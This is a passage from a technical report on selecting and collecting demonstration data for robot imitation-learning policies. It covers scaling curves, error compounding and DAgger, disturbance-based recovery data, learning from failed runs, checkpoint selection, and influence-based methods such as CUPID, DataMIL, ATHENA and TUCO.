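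On a real robot, the method beat the alternatives by up to 26% (apparently percentage points) in tests of folding a towel, putting a computer mouse in a drawer, and picking and placing a tomato. Each policy had roughly 15 trials, so 26 points is about four trials, and a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The largest gap among several comparisons also tends to exaggerate the true advantage. In two of the tasks, curves fitted with 0 to 60 demonstrations of a pair closely predicted the success rates at 80 and 160, which is better evidence for the method.

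In all three tasks used to fine-tune π0, which had already been pretrained on robot data, extra data helped most when it varied visual factors such as lighting, table texture and camera position. More variation in the positions of objects and the robot helped little. The starting data probably covered those positions well already, since the towel, for example, stayed within a 5 cm by 5 cm square. A robot that has to reach across a dining table might need more variation in positions instead.

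### A cheaper version that uses embeddings

Testing every policy on hardware takes most of the human effort. In the cheaper version, the team photographs the starting scenes in the target environments and compares them with the first images of the training demonstrations. With $\phi$ for the policy's embedding of an image, $E$ for the set of target images and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of training images, the score that replaces the success rate is

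$$\bar c = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x \in E} \max_{x_j \in \mathcal{D}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x_j)\big)$$

(This leaves out a step that rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1.) Like the distances described earlier, this measure of coverage is based on the nearest training example. Every policy still has to be trained, because each one computes its own embeddings, but none has to be run on the robot.

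Zha and colleagues tested the embedding version on three simulated tasks. With 100 more demonstrations, average success was 66.9% using embeddings, 68.6% using measured success rates and 64.1% with equal collection. With 20 more, the embedding version was slightly ahead of the version using measured success rates, and both were about ten percentage points above equal collection. In the cube-pulling task with 20 more demonstrations, success was 73.5% with one nearest example in the average and 41.7% with five, although the paper describes the results as insensitive to this number.

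For π0, embeddings identified the most valuable pair in two of the three real tasks. Like RADAR, they compare first images, so they miss anything those images don't show.

### What the curves cost and leave out

At four policies per curve, the eight factors of the table-clearing robot require 16 policies if the team groups them into four pairs, 32 if it treats each factor alone, and 112 if it tests all 28 pairs. With 15 trials per policy, the team would run 240, 480 or 1,680 rollouts on hardware before recording the next demonstration. For a budget of 100 demonstrations, the estimate would often take more work than collecting the data. The method makes more sense when the next batch is large or each demonstration takes a lot of work to record.

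The curves cover only the listed factors, so the eight used here would not show that the robot needs recordings with people in the room. If every curve is flat but the robot still succeeds only half the time, more data on the listed factors will do little. The cause may be a missing factor or a precision limit of the kind that Xu and colleagues describe. Because each demonstration varies one factor, the curves also give no direct information about combinations, such as a clear glass in direct sun.

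An average success rate counts a broken glass and a badly placed plate equally. The procedure works with any score, though, so a team can subtract more for dangerous mistakes. It may then give knives a larger share of the budget than their 2% of the load would suggest.

The formula for $P_i$ is based on the number of demonstrations, but the cost of collecting them depends on the hours they take. Suppose the 100 demonstrations varying object position and table height take 25 hours, because someone has to adjust the table, and the 100 varying lighting and table surface take 5. The predicted gain is 12 points for position and height, or about 0.5 points per hour, and 4 points for lighting and surface, or 0.8 per hour. The lighting and surface data should then be collected first, although its predicted gain is a third as large.

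Predictions become less reliable as the budget grows, so Zha and colleagues suggest an adaptive version in which the team collects part of the data, tests the robot again and only then chooses the next factors. A team with a budget of 500 demonstrations could pause after the first 100 and check whether the best pair is still improving before collecting the other 400 for it.

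## Collecting data on mistakes and recovery

Scaling curves can show which rooms, objects and positions to record next, but not how to cover the states that a policy reaches through its own errors. Competent operators seldom record those states, so the policy may not learn to recover from them, and a small error, such as letting a plate slip, can lead to a bigger one.

### How errors accumulate

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the policy $\pi$ picks a wrong action in a state the expert $\pi^*$ would visit, $T$ the number of steps in the task, and $J$ the expected cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

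$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is there because the policy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and the other because a mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 300 steps (ten seconds at 30 actions a second), the extra cost can be as high as 90.

Suppose a single mistake spoils every step from then on. In a 300-step task, the chance of at least one mistake is 26%, and an average of about 41 steps go wrong. In a 600-step task, the average is about 149, nearly four times as many for twice the length.

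The usual remedy is to collect corrections in the states the policy actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The current policy runs, and an expert supplies the right action for every state it visits. The computer adds these examples to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. If the final policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself, then

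$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.3 instead of 90.

That comparison overstates the benefit of corrections, because the two formulas measure $\epsilon$ in different states. A policy that errs once in 1,000 steps on the expert's path will probably err more often among half-fallen plates, even after training on corrections. The value of $u$ also depends on whether the expert can recover. If the robot sets a plate down crookedly, $u$ is roughly the few steps needed to straighten it. If it drops a glass on a tiled floor, nobody can undo the mistake, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. Corrections then don't guarantee an improvement, and the robot has to learn to avoid the mistake.

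### What later theory changed

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses a logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the upper bound on the gap between policy and expert then grows linearly with task length, as it does with corrections. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that one network handles every step, and that this network can represent the expert exactly. Under those assumptions alone, corrections can't improve on the bound. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections probably help in practice, but they consider existing theory too coarse to explain why.

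Their result doesn't carry over well to robot arms because it requires the policy to reproduce the expert's exact action most of the time. That is possible when the action is a word or a move in a game, but a joint angle is a continuous number, and a learned policy will almost never output exactly the same one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions the policy's error in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. For example, a deviation of 0.1 mm that grows by 2% a step reaches about 4 cm after 300 steps.

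The proof uses two systems with different physics, each with its own expert. Their demonstrations are too similar to tell apart, but the actions that keep one system steady destabilise the other, so a policy that imitates the demonstrations well must fail on one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any learned policy. The proof covers a worst case and doesn't show that a task like loading a dishwasher has this problem. It also applies only to smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Policies that output action chunks or generate actions by removing noise can avoid this failure. If the system itself is unstable, however, no policy trained only on the expert's normal runs can avoid it in every case, so the data has to change.

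Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two common practices can prevent errors from growing exponentially, with no need for repeated rounds of corrections. Sufficiently long action chunks are enough if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms come close to this because a built-in controller moves them to the commanded position and holds them there. But an object in the gripper, such as a plate, can still be unstable. For systems that lack this stability, they proved that adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording is enough, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances.

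### Corrections, noise and deliberate disturbance

After a real robot has run, an operator can't easily go back and give the correct joint positions for 30 time steps per second. Teams usually have the operator take over when the policy is about to fail instead, as in DUO Policy. These corrections are specific to one policy's mistakes, and collecting them requires a policy that is already good enough to run.

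Operators can record recoveries without a policy if the computer adds a small random error, or noise, to each command. The gripper strays and the operator steers it back, so the recordings include both the deviation and the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on simulated running and walking bodies, simple noise did about as well as repeated corrections on one body and was more reliable on the other. The policies in those tests received the exact state of the body instead of camera images. Noise of a few millimetres would give the table-clearing robot examples of an off-centre gripper, but hardly ever examples of a plate wedged sideways in the rack.

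In adversarial data collection, one person controls the robot while another interferes, for example by wedging a plate, turning an object round or putting a packed item back on the table. The operator carries on without restarting, so the recordings show how to deal with the results of mistakes without the operator having to make them. The recordings don't depend on any particular policy, but the person interfering has to guess which situations a policy will get into.

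### A graph of demonstrated transitions

Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, tested this method on packing groceries, taking apart LEGO structures and folding clothes. They used the recordings for midtraining, a stage between broad pretraining and training for a specific task. In simulation, a program made the disturbances.

The team wanted data that contains difficult states and also shows ways out of them. They call this "connected behavioural coverage" and measure it with a graph. The nodes are simplified states, and an arrow from one node to another means that some recording shows the change. A function $\phi$ assigns each observation to a simplified state. If segment $i$ of a recording starts at observation $s_{b_i}$ and ends at $s_{e_i}$, then $u_i = \phi(s_{b_i})$ and $v_i = \phi(s_{e_i})$. For the demonstrations from dataset $\mathcal{D}$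 that fit within $B$ recorded hours,

$$E_{\mathcal{D}}(B) = \{(u_i, v_i) : u_i \neq v_i\}, \qquad \text{CBC}(\mathcal{D}; B) = |E_{\mathcal{D}}(B)|$$

Each arrow counts once, however many recordings show it. In the main version, a state is an object and its location. For example, a cracker box can be on the table or in one of three trays, so 12 transitions are possible. The standard demonstrations contained three of these transitions and the recordings with disturbances contained seven, although both datasets showed the box in all four places.

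For the same number of recorded hours, the recordings with disturbances contained 85 distinct transitions in simulated packing, compared with 54 in standard demonstrations. The counts were 125 and 72 in real packing, and 19 and 15 in LEGO disassembly. New states explain little of the difference in real packing. When Kshitiz and colleagues counted only transitions between the 82 states found in both datasets, the counts were still 121 and 72. The gap also widened with more data. The fitted trends imply that doubling the hours of real packing increases the number of distinct transitions by about 29% with disturbances and 11% without.

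### What the disturbances did for success

The team trained π0.5 on each dataset and compared the resulting policies. "Unfamiliar" tasks have goals and arrangements that were not in the training data.

| Tasks | Standard demonstrations | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated packing, all 20 tasks | 54.7% | 69.7% |
| Simulated packing, 12 unfamiliar tasks | 62.7% | 79.2% |
| Simulated packing, 5 long unfamiliar tasks | 39.2% | 57.6% |
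| LEGO, one structure | 5/20 | 19/20 |
| LEGO, two structures | 2/20 | 6/20 |
| Packing nine groceries, real robot | 4/20 | 12/20 |
| Folding pants | 3/20 | 14/20 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 5/20 | 9/20 |

The simulated results come from one training run per dataset, so random variation between training runs could explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the policy trained with disturbances did at least as well on all 20 simulated tasks and better on all the real ones.

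Some of the gain may have little to do with recovery. The long unfamiliar tasks involve moving items out of trays or between them, and a program that keeps putting items in the wrong place makes the operator demonstrate those same moves. But average success also rose from 2.5% to 18.5% on four long familiar tasks that only required placing eight to ten objects. Recovery is a more likely explanation there, since a long task gives the robot more chances to drop something. The policy also benefited more from extra time. Of its runs on unfamiliar tasks that were unfinished after four minutes, 12.0% succeeded by six minutes, compared with 4.6% for the policy trained on standard demonstrations.

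At the smallest amount of data, the disturbances did harm. These are success rates on the 12 unfamiliar tasks:

| Recorded hours | Standard demonstrations | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| 1.3 | 26.8% | 43.2% |
| 2.6 | 46.5% | 60.3% |
| 5.2 | 58.7% | 69.3% |

With 40 minutes of data, the policy may have had too few examples of ordinary packing to learn it. Sirigiri and colleagues similarly found that variety can hurt when a task is hard and data is scarce. It therefore makes sense to record some plain demonstrations first. With more data, 2.6 hours with disturbances worked about as well as 5.2 hours without. On a real robot, each hour with disturbances takes two people, so halving the hours would halve the time on the robot but save no labour. The study didn't compare the methods using the same amount of labour.

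The benefit of this data also depended on the model. A camera image may look the same whether the robot is about to make its first attempt at a grasp or has just failed one, though the right next movement differs. Xu and colleagues had seen a similar problem when demonstrations with extra corrections made precise peg insertion harder to learn. Kshitiz and colleagues therefore gave the policy its last 120 actions, about two seconds of movement in the packing tasks. On the long unfamiliar tasks, this history raised success from 41.6% to 57.6% for policies trained on demonstrations with disturbances, but by only about 4 points for those trained on standard demonstrations. Without the history, the advantage of the disturbances was about 6 points instead of 18.

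A separate planner also told the policy which step to do next. When the policy received only the overall instruction, its success rate on the same tasks was 20.0% with disturbances and 4.8% without. The general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra planned the LEGO task correctly when it controlled the arms directly, but finished only one of nine runs, which took 88 minutes.

Adding variety to the actions alone did not have the same effect. The team trained on the standard demonstrations using PostBC, a method that adds noise to the recorded actions during training. This reached 64.0% on the unfamiliar tasks, only slightly above the 62.7% without PostBC. Noise added after recording doesn't move the robot, so the data contains no new states and no examples of recovering from them.

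Training with disturbances also seems to have made the policy rely less on a shortcut. In real-world packing, the policy trained on standard demonstrations packed a bag of chips in 11 of 20 trials when told to pack a toy yak. The policy trained with disturbances packed an unrequested item in 3 of 20. Items that keep returning to the table may disrupt any fixed packing order that a policy could follow instead of the instruction, but the team did not test this explanation.

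Policies that recover more often also need fewer attempts to collect successes they can train on. In simulation, the team let each policy attempt the long unfamiliar tasks until it had 50 successes per task, and trained it on those successes along the way. The policy trained with disturbances needed an average of 160 attempts per task, and the other needed 3,810. The first policy's success rate rose from 57.6% to 73.2%, and the other's rose from 39.2% to 52.0%. On the real packing robot, after each policy had collected 20 successes, the first improved from 12 to 17 successes in 20 trials, and the other stayed at 4.

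### How the definition of a state changes the count

A count of transitions is hard to interpret without knowing how states are defined. Suppose the table-clearing team records only whether a plate is on the table, in the sink or in the rack. These three states allow six possible transitions. If the team splits the rack into "in its slot" and "wedged", there are four states and 12 possible transitions, and the team can see that its data lacks the step from wedged to slot. With only one state there are no transitions to count, and if every observation is its own state, every segment is a new transition and the count is just the number of segments.

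Kshitiz and colleagues' main definition omits the object's position and orientation within its location, the rest of the scene, and the goal. If a jar falls over on the table and the operator stands it up, the count doesn't change. Two different grasps that move a jar from the table to the same box count as one transition. The count therefore misses much of the fine movement that the team wanted to broaden.

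As a check, they grouped images by the features that π0.5 computes from them and treated each group as a state. The recordings with disturbances again had more transitions, and the difference grew with the number of groups. The difference shrank when both datasets supplied the same number of segments, so part of it comes from the recordings with disturbances having more segments per hour.

In this report's terms, the count is also a measure of diversity, because it involves no target distribution. Taking a clean plate out of the rack and putting it back on the table adds as much to the count as freeing a wedged glass. The count doesn't track success closely across tasks either. With disturbances, LEGO disassembly had only 27% more transitions, yet success with one structure rose from 5 to 19 in 20. Real packing had 74% more, and success rose from 4 to 12. The tasks differ too much for a firm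 conclusion, but a team would do better to list the recoveries its robot needs and check the data for each one than to maximise the total.

### Learning from failed runs

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) let π0.5 attempt tasks in simulation and used its failures in two ways. They used a motion planner to turn some of the failures into successes, then added these to the ordinary training data. They also trained a second action generator on the uncorrected failures to predict what a failing policy would do.

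Their method, AFIL, uses both generators when the robot acts. The model builds an action chunk by gradually removing noise, and at each stage the computer adjusts the prediction of the success generator, $\epsilon_{\text{succ}}$, to move it away from that of the failure generator, $\epsilon_{\text{fail}}$:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\text{succ}} - \hat\lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{fail}}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \alpha\big(1 - \cos(\epsilon_{\text{succ}}, \epsilon_{\text{fail}})\big)$$

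If both predictions point the same way, $\hat\lambda$ is zero and nothing changes. The adjustment grows as the predictions diverge. This matters because a failed run often starts with the same reach towards the plate as a successful one.

The tests with unfamiliar objects or cluttered scenes separate the effect of the corrected runs from the effect of the second generator. Each percentage comes from 75 simulated rollouts.

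| Task | Successful demonstrations only | With corrected failures | With corrected failures and AFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cylinder upright | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stacking cubes amid clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sorting fruit | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

On average, the corrected runs added 36 points, and steering away from failures added about 8 more. No control used an equal number of extra ordinary demonstrations, so some of the 36 points may come from having more data. On familiar tasks, the corrected runs added 14 points and steering added 10.

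Failures can also help without corrections. When the robot had to put a bowl on a plate and a spoon in the bowl, AFIL raised success from 38.6% to 50.7% without any corrected runs. Zheng and colleagues tested the same trained model with and without the adjustment on a real arm that had to pick up a yellow cube. It succeeded in 92% of trials with the adjustment and 50% without it. That is a large difference for 50 trials each, but the test involved one object and five starting positions.

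Failed runs take little effort to collect, because the robot produces them anyway and someone only has to mark them as failures. Correcting them is harder outside simulation, where no planner has the exact position of every object. For the table-clearing robot, a person would have to put the plate back in its wedged position and demonstrate how to free it. The evidence from unfamiliar scenes suggests that these corrections are worth the effort and that uncorrected failures are a useful addition.

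### Abilities that fade during training

A policy can also lose the ability to succeed in difficult situations after it has learned it. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, tracked this by starting a policy several times from the same state. If it succeeds with probability $q(c)$ from starting state $c$, the average chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = \mathbb{E}_c\big[1 - (1 - q(c))^k\big]$$

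The researchers call this "coverage" when $k$ is large. Unlike a dataset's coverage of a target, it is a property of the policy.

A policy's average success rate can rise while its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts falls. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time from an easy position and 20% from a hard one. Averaged over the two positions, its success rate is 40% and its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 95%. After more training, it succeeds 90% of the time from the easy position and never from the hard one. Its average success rate has risen to 45%, but its average chance of at least one success in ten attempts has dropped to 50%.

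Sun and colleagues found this pattern in simulation, both for policies trained from scratch on one task and for π0.5 trained on 65 tasks. $P_k$ peaked earlier in training for larger $k$. They attribute the decline after the peak to overfitting. Two policies trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task at first gave increasingly similar outputs for new images, but their outputs became less similar as each policy fitted its own set more closely. Late in training, the error on held-out data rose most for observations with few similar training examples. Recoveries are rare in ordinary demonstrations, so the ability to recover may be among the first to decline, although the study did not measure recoveries separately.

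The loss matters most if training is to continue. The team compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one that had similar average success but a higher $P_k$. For each checkpoint, they collected rollouts, added the successful ones to the data, and trained new policies. Policies trained with the earlier checkpoint's rollouts succeeded 37.1% of the time on a threading task, compared with 32.1% for the final checkpoint's, and 55.8% compared with 50.2% on putting away a mug. The earlier checkpoint was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning and for fine-tuning on demonstrations of new tasks.

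The method chooses a checkpoint without running the robot. For each held-out observation, it samples many action chunks from the policy and ranks them by their distance from the demonstrated one. The nearest samples indicate whether the policy can still produce a good action, and the farthest show how badly it can miss. As training goes on, the nearest samples start to get worse while the farthest are still improving. The method therefore scores each checkpoint on both, compares checkpoints by the worse of their two scores, and picks the best.

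On a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block into place, this method selected the checkpoint from epoch 46 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). That checkpoint's average success rate was 10 percentage points higher than the final checkpoint's, and its rate of success within five attempts was 20 points higher. The real-robot evidence is limited because there were only 20 starting positions, so a 20-point difference is just four positions.

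Saving checkpoints costs almost nothing compared with recording demonstrations. Before paying for more recoveries, the table-clearing team should test an earlier checkpoint on the situations where the final one fails. If the final checkpoint never frees a wedged glass but an earlier one sometimes does, the data already contains enough to learn from, and letting the earlier policy practise may be cheaper than spending another week wedging glasses by hand to record recoveries.

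## Tracing success and failure back to individual demonstrations

After a round of tests, a team knows which attempts failed but not which demonstrations led the policy to fail. If the team knew which demonstrations made the policy better or worse at the target task, it could decide which to keep, which to drop and which kinds to record more of. The direct test is to remove one demonstration, train the policy again and repeat the rollouts. Testing 10,000 demonstrations this way would take 10,000 training runs, and random variation between runs would hide the effect of a single demonstration anyway, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

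### Influence functions

An influence function gives the effect on a test measure of giving one training example slightly more weight. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters after training, $\ell(z;\theta)$ the training loss on example $z$, and $f(\theta)$ a test measure where higher is better. Adding a small weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on $z$ shifts the trained parameters a little, and the influence is the rate at which $f$ changes as a result:

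$$\Psi(z) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

The last term, with the minus sign, is the direction in which the extra weight pushes the parameters. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how much the rest of the data limits movement in each direction. Removing one of $n$ examples changes $f$ by about $-\Psi(z)/n$.

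Suppose a policy learns a single number, the height $\theta$ at which to close the gripper on a plate. In three demonstrations, the gripper closes at 8, 10 and 18 mm. Training with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, where $z$ is a demonstrated height, gives their average, 12 mm. The right height is 10 mm, so the test measure is $-\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$.

| Demonstration | Influence | Predicted change if removed | Actual change |
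|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | +8 | −2.7 | −6.0 |
| 10 mm | +4 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| 18 mm | −12 | +4.0 | +1.5 |

The estimates rank the demonstrations correctly and identify the harmful one, but they get the sizes of the effects wrong because removing a third of the data is a large change. The 8 mm demonstration scores higher than the perfect one only because it offsets the 18 mm one. Without the 18 mm demonstration, the average would be 9 mm and the 8 mm demonstration would become harmful.

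### From single predictions to whole runs

For an image classifier, $f$ can be the accuracy on labelled test images. But a robot's success depends on hundreds of decisions in a row, each of which changes what the cameras see next, and nobody has labelled the right action for each moment of a rollout. A low training loss doesn't guarantee success either.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore measure influence on the policy's expected return $J$, the average of $R(\tau)$ over its rollouts $\tau$, with $R = 1$ for a success and $R = -1$ for a failure. The return depends on the physics of the scene, which has no known formula to differentiate. But changing the policy's parameters changes only the robot's choices and not the physics, so a standard result from reinforcement learning gives the gradient of $J$ from the rollouts alone. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

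$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(o',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(o,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((o',a'),(o,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the length of a run, and $\Psi_a$ is the influence of one recorded moment $(o,a)$ on the log-probability of an action $a'$ that the robot took when it observed $o'$. A demonstration's score rises if it makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and falls if it makes the actions in failed ones more likely.

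In practice, the method has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the existing demonstrations.
2. Run it and mark each rollout as a success or a failure. The team used 100 rollouts in simulation and 25 on a real robot.
3. Estimate the influence of every recorded moment on every action in the rollouts.
4. Add up the influences for each demonstration, counting those on failed rollouts as negative.
5. Remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or add the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and train again.

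### What CUPID kept and removed

In one real-robot task, the arm had to pull a book off a shelf. It could pull horizontally if the book stood alone, but had to pull upwards if another book lay on top. Of 120 demonstrations, 60 showed a lone book against a white background, 20 a covered book against white and 40 a covered book against a dark background. A white background therefore predicted a horizontal pull. In tests against white, the policy trained on all the data succeeded 44% of the time and often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't, making the upper book fall. Success rose to 84% after CUPID, which had no labels for the background, removed half the demonstrations. Another method, which learns to distinguish the states in failed rollouts from those in successful ones, seems to have attributed the failures to the upper book instead of the background.

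Another task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in 40 the operator picked it up and repositioned it. For the test, the team changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced those failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the data it selected succeeded in 84–88% of trials. Each policy had only 25 trials, so these rates are imprecise, but the rise from zero is far larger than the margin of error.

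Filtering doesn't always help. Agia and colleagues also used three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each, recorded by operators of varying skill. About 15% of the data was enough for lifting an object. On a harder task, Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse. On Transport, which needs two arms, they used a variant of CUPID that also penalises erratic demonstrations. With fewer than 100 demonstrations, it produced a better policy than a published one trained on all 300. This variant failed with the bin because it misclassified the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as poor.

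### Choosing from large collections without running the robot

CUPID improves a dataset for one task and needs rollouts of that task. A team that has a few demonstrations of a new task and wants to add useful parts of Open X-Embodiment has a different problem, which Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, address with datamodels. A datamodel predicts how well a policy would perform after training on any subset $S$ of the data. The simplest kind adds up one fixed contribution $c_i$ per example:

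$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The team trained many small policies on random subsets of the data and used linear regression to find each example's contribution. For larger policies, it differentiated through the training steps to compute how each example's weight affects the result.

To avoid rollouts, DataMIL replaces success with the policy's loss on held-out demonstrations of the target task. Dass and colleagues found this loss good enough for ranking data, though they consider it a noisy predictor of success, and Allshire and colleagues found that loss did not predict which checkpoint would succeed. On four simulated tasks, data chosen by loss gave only slightly lower success than data chosen by measured success. The collection in that test included many poor trajectories from a partly trained policy, which may be easier to detect than small flaws in human demonstrations.

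On 50 simulated tasks, policies trained on the tenth of the data that DataMIL selected beat the best alternative by about 10% on average. DataMIL also had the highest average on ten longer tasks, but on one involving soup and sauce it scored 39%, compared with 50% for a method that matches the motion visible in the images. DataMIL's advantage over two similarity-based methods shrank once the share of data selected reached 20%.

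The team then selected recordings from Open X-Embodiment to train policies for real robots, including one robot that is not in the collection, and DataMIL again did better than the alternatives. The highest- and lowest-ranked recordings often looked alike. The team suspects that similar scenes came with different actions, some of which mislead the policy. If so, a search for similar images would not separate the high-ranked recordings from the low-ranked ones.

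### One demonstration, several tasks

A demonstration can help with one task and hurt another. In this invented example for the table-clearing robot, each number is the influence of a demonstration on success with plates or with glasses:

| Demonstration | Plates | Glasses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, set down quickly | +9 | −4 | +5 |
| Plate, set down slowly | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Glass, set down slowly | −1 | +3 | +2 |
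| Glass, freed after wedging | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A team that keeps the two demonstrations with the highest sums loses both glass demonstrations and keeps the one that most harms performance on glasses. The plate scores dominate the sums partly because they are larger, and they may be larger only because the recordings are longer or the movements differ in kind.

In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used six real-robot tasks with 120 demonstrations of each. When they kept two-thirds of the data using a single ranking, they kept 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. ATHENA instead ranks each demonstration twice, by its influence on its own task and by its influence on all the others. It converts both ranks to a scale from almost 0 to 1 and multiplies them, so a poor rank on either gives a low score.

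A single π0 model trained on the two-thirds of the data selected by this rule succeeded in 68% of trials across the six tasks, compared with 60% for a model trained on all the data and 50% for one trained on a random two-thirds. Each model was tested in 150 trials, so the lead over random selection is convincing, but the 8-point lead over the full data could be chance.

In simulation, the team started with 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks. Removing half of the demonstrations left average success in ordinary scenes almost unchanged, at 43.4%, and raised it from 15.4% to 17.3% in scenes with random changes. But the effect varied widely by task, and success in ordinary scenes fell on at least 28 of the 50. Success at placing an empty cup dropped from 72% to 52%, while success at moving a can next to a pot rose from 19% to 48%. Small drops may be noise, but a buyer who needs the robot to place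 cups would have been better off with the full dataset.

Xu and colleagues also tested a mixture of 1,650 ordinary and randomised demonstrations of three tasks. Removing half of them raised success from 36.3% to 48.3% in ordinary scenes and from 37.0% to 42.3% in randomised ones. The same method made little difference with 150 ordinary demonstrations, which contained little redundant data.

The data chosen for π0 seemed to help π0.5 even more. Removing a tenth of the demonstrations raised π0.5's average success from 41.3% to 52.5%. But the π0.5 model trained on all the demonstrations clicked a bell in only 6% of ordinary scenes, compared with 85% of the randomised scenes, which were supposed to be harder. Something other than the extra demonstrations may therefore have gone wrong in that training run.

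### Weighting whole sub-datasets

Re-Mix, which did poorly in the budget comparison by Zha and colleagues, works at a much coarser level. It gives each sub-dataset in a collection a weight that determines how often training draws from it. It adapts DoReMi, a method for mixing the text sources used to train a language model.

The method first trains a reference policy on the collection. It then trains a second policy and shifts weight towards the sub-datasets where that policy's error most exceeds the reference's. Suppose the second policy's error is 0.30 on sub-dataset A and 0.20 on sub-dataset B, while the reference's is 0.28 on A and 0.10 on B. B gets more weight, although the second policy's error is lower there, because the larger gap shows that the policy has more left to learn from B.

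Re-Mix needs no rollouts, and it suits pretraining a general policy on many sources. But a single weight for each sub-dataset can't separate its good recordings from its bad ones. A sub-dataset can also have a lot left to learn and still be irrelevant to a task such as loading a dishwasher. Zha and colleagues used the weights to decide what to record next, so their comparison doesn't show how well Re-Mix works for its original purpose.

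### Simulated demonstrations for a real robot

CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it may choose many that have nearly the same effect. Suppose three demonstrations affect three successful rollouts by (4, 1, 1), (4, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 4). Each totals 6, so CUPID ranks them equally. After choosing one of the first two, it makes sense to choose the third, because it supports a rollout that the first two barely affect.

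*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds this preference into the selection. It splits each demonstration's list of effects into its overall contribution to success and the pattern that remains. It discards candidates that contribute little or nothing to success, then picks demonstrations one at a time, favouring those that contribute a lot and add a pattern missing from those already chosen. Methods that select only for variety, such as FAKTUAL, don't check whether a demonstration contributes to success.

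For the real-robot test, the team had ten successful real rollouts per task and 1,200 simulated demonstrations. They used the real rollouts both as training data and for scoring. Each percentage comes from 40 trials.

| Simulated data added | Inserting a peg | Stacking cubes | Cupcake task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
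| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen by FAKTUAL | 10.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 61.7% |
| 600 chosen by DataMIL | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

The choice of simulated demonstrations mattered far more here than their number. The evidence that TUCO improves on CUPID is weaker. The two differ by only three trials out of 40 on the peg task, and when Zhu and colleagues moved data between two simulators, the preference for new patterns added only 2.1 points on average.

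### Cost, approximation and missing data

Scoring the data takes about as much computing as training the policy, according to Agia and colleagues, or several times as much, according to Dass and colleagues. For π0 and 50 tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the standard calculation would take about 8,055 hours on a graphics processor. ATHENA cut this to 25.7 hours by compressing the gradients and keeping only the main directions in which they vary. That figure covers the influence calculation but not the rollouts, which on a real robot may take more time than the calculation. Another way to save computing is to choose data with a small policy and train a large one on it, which worked when the CUPID team trained π0 on its selections.

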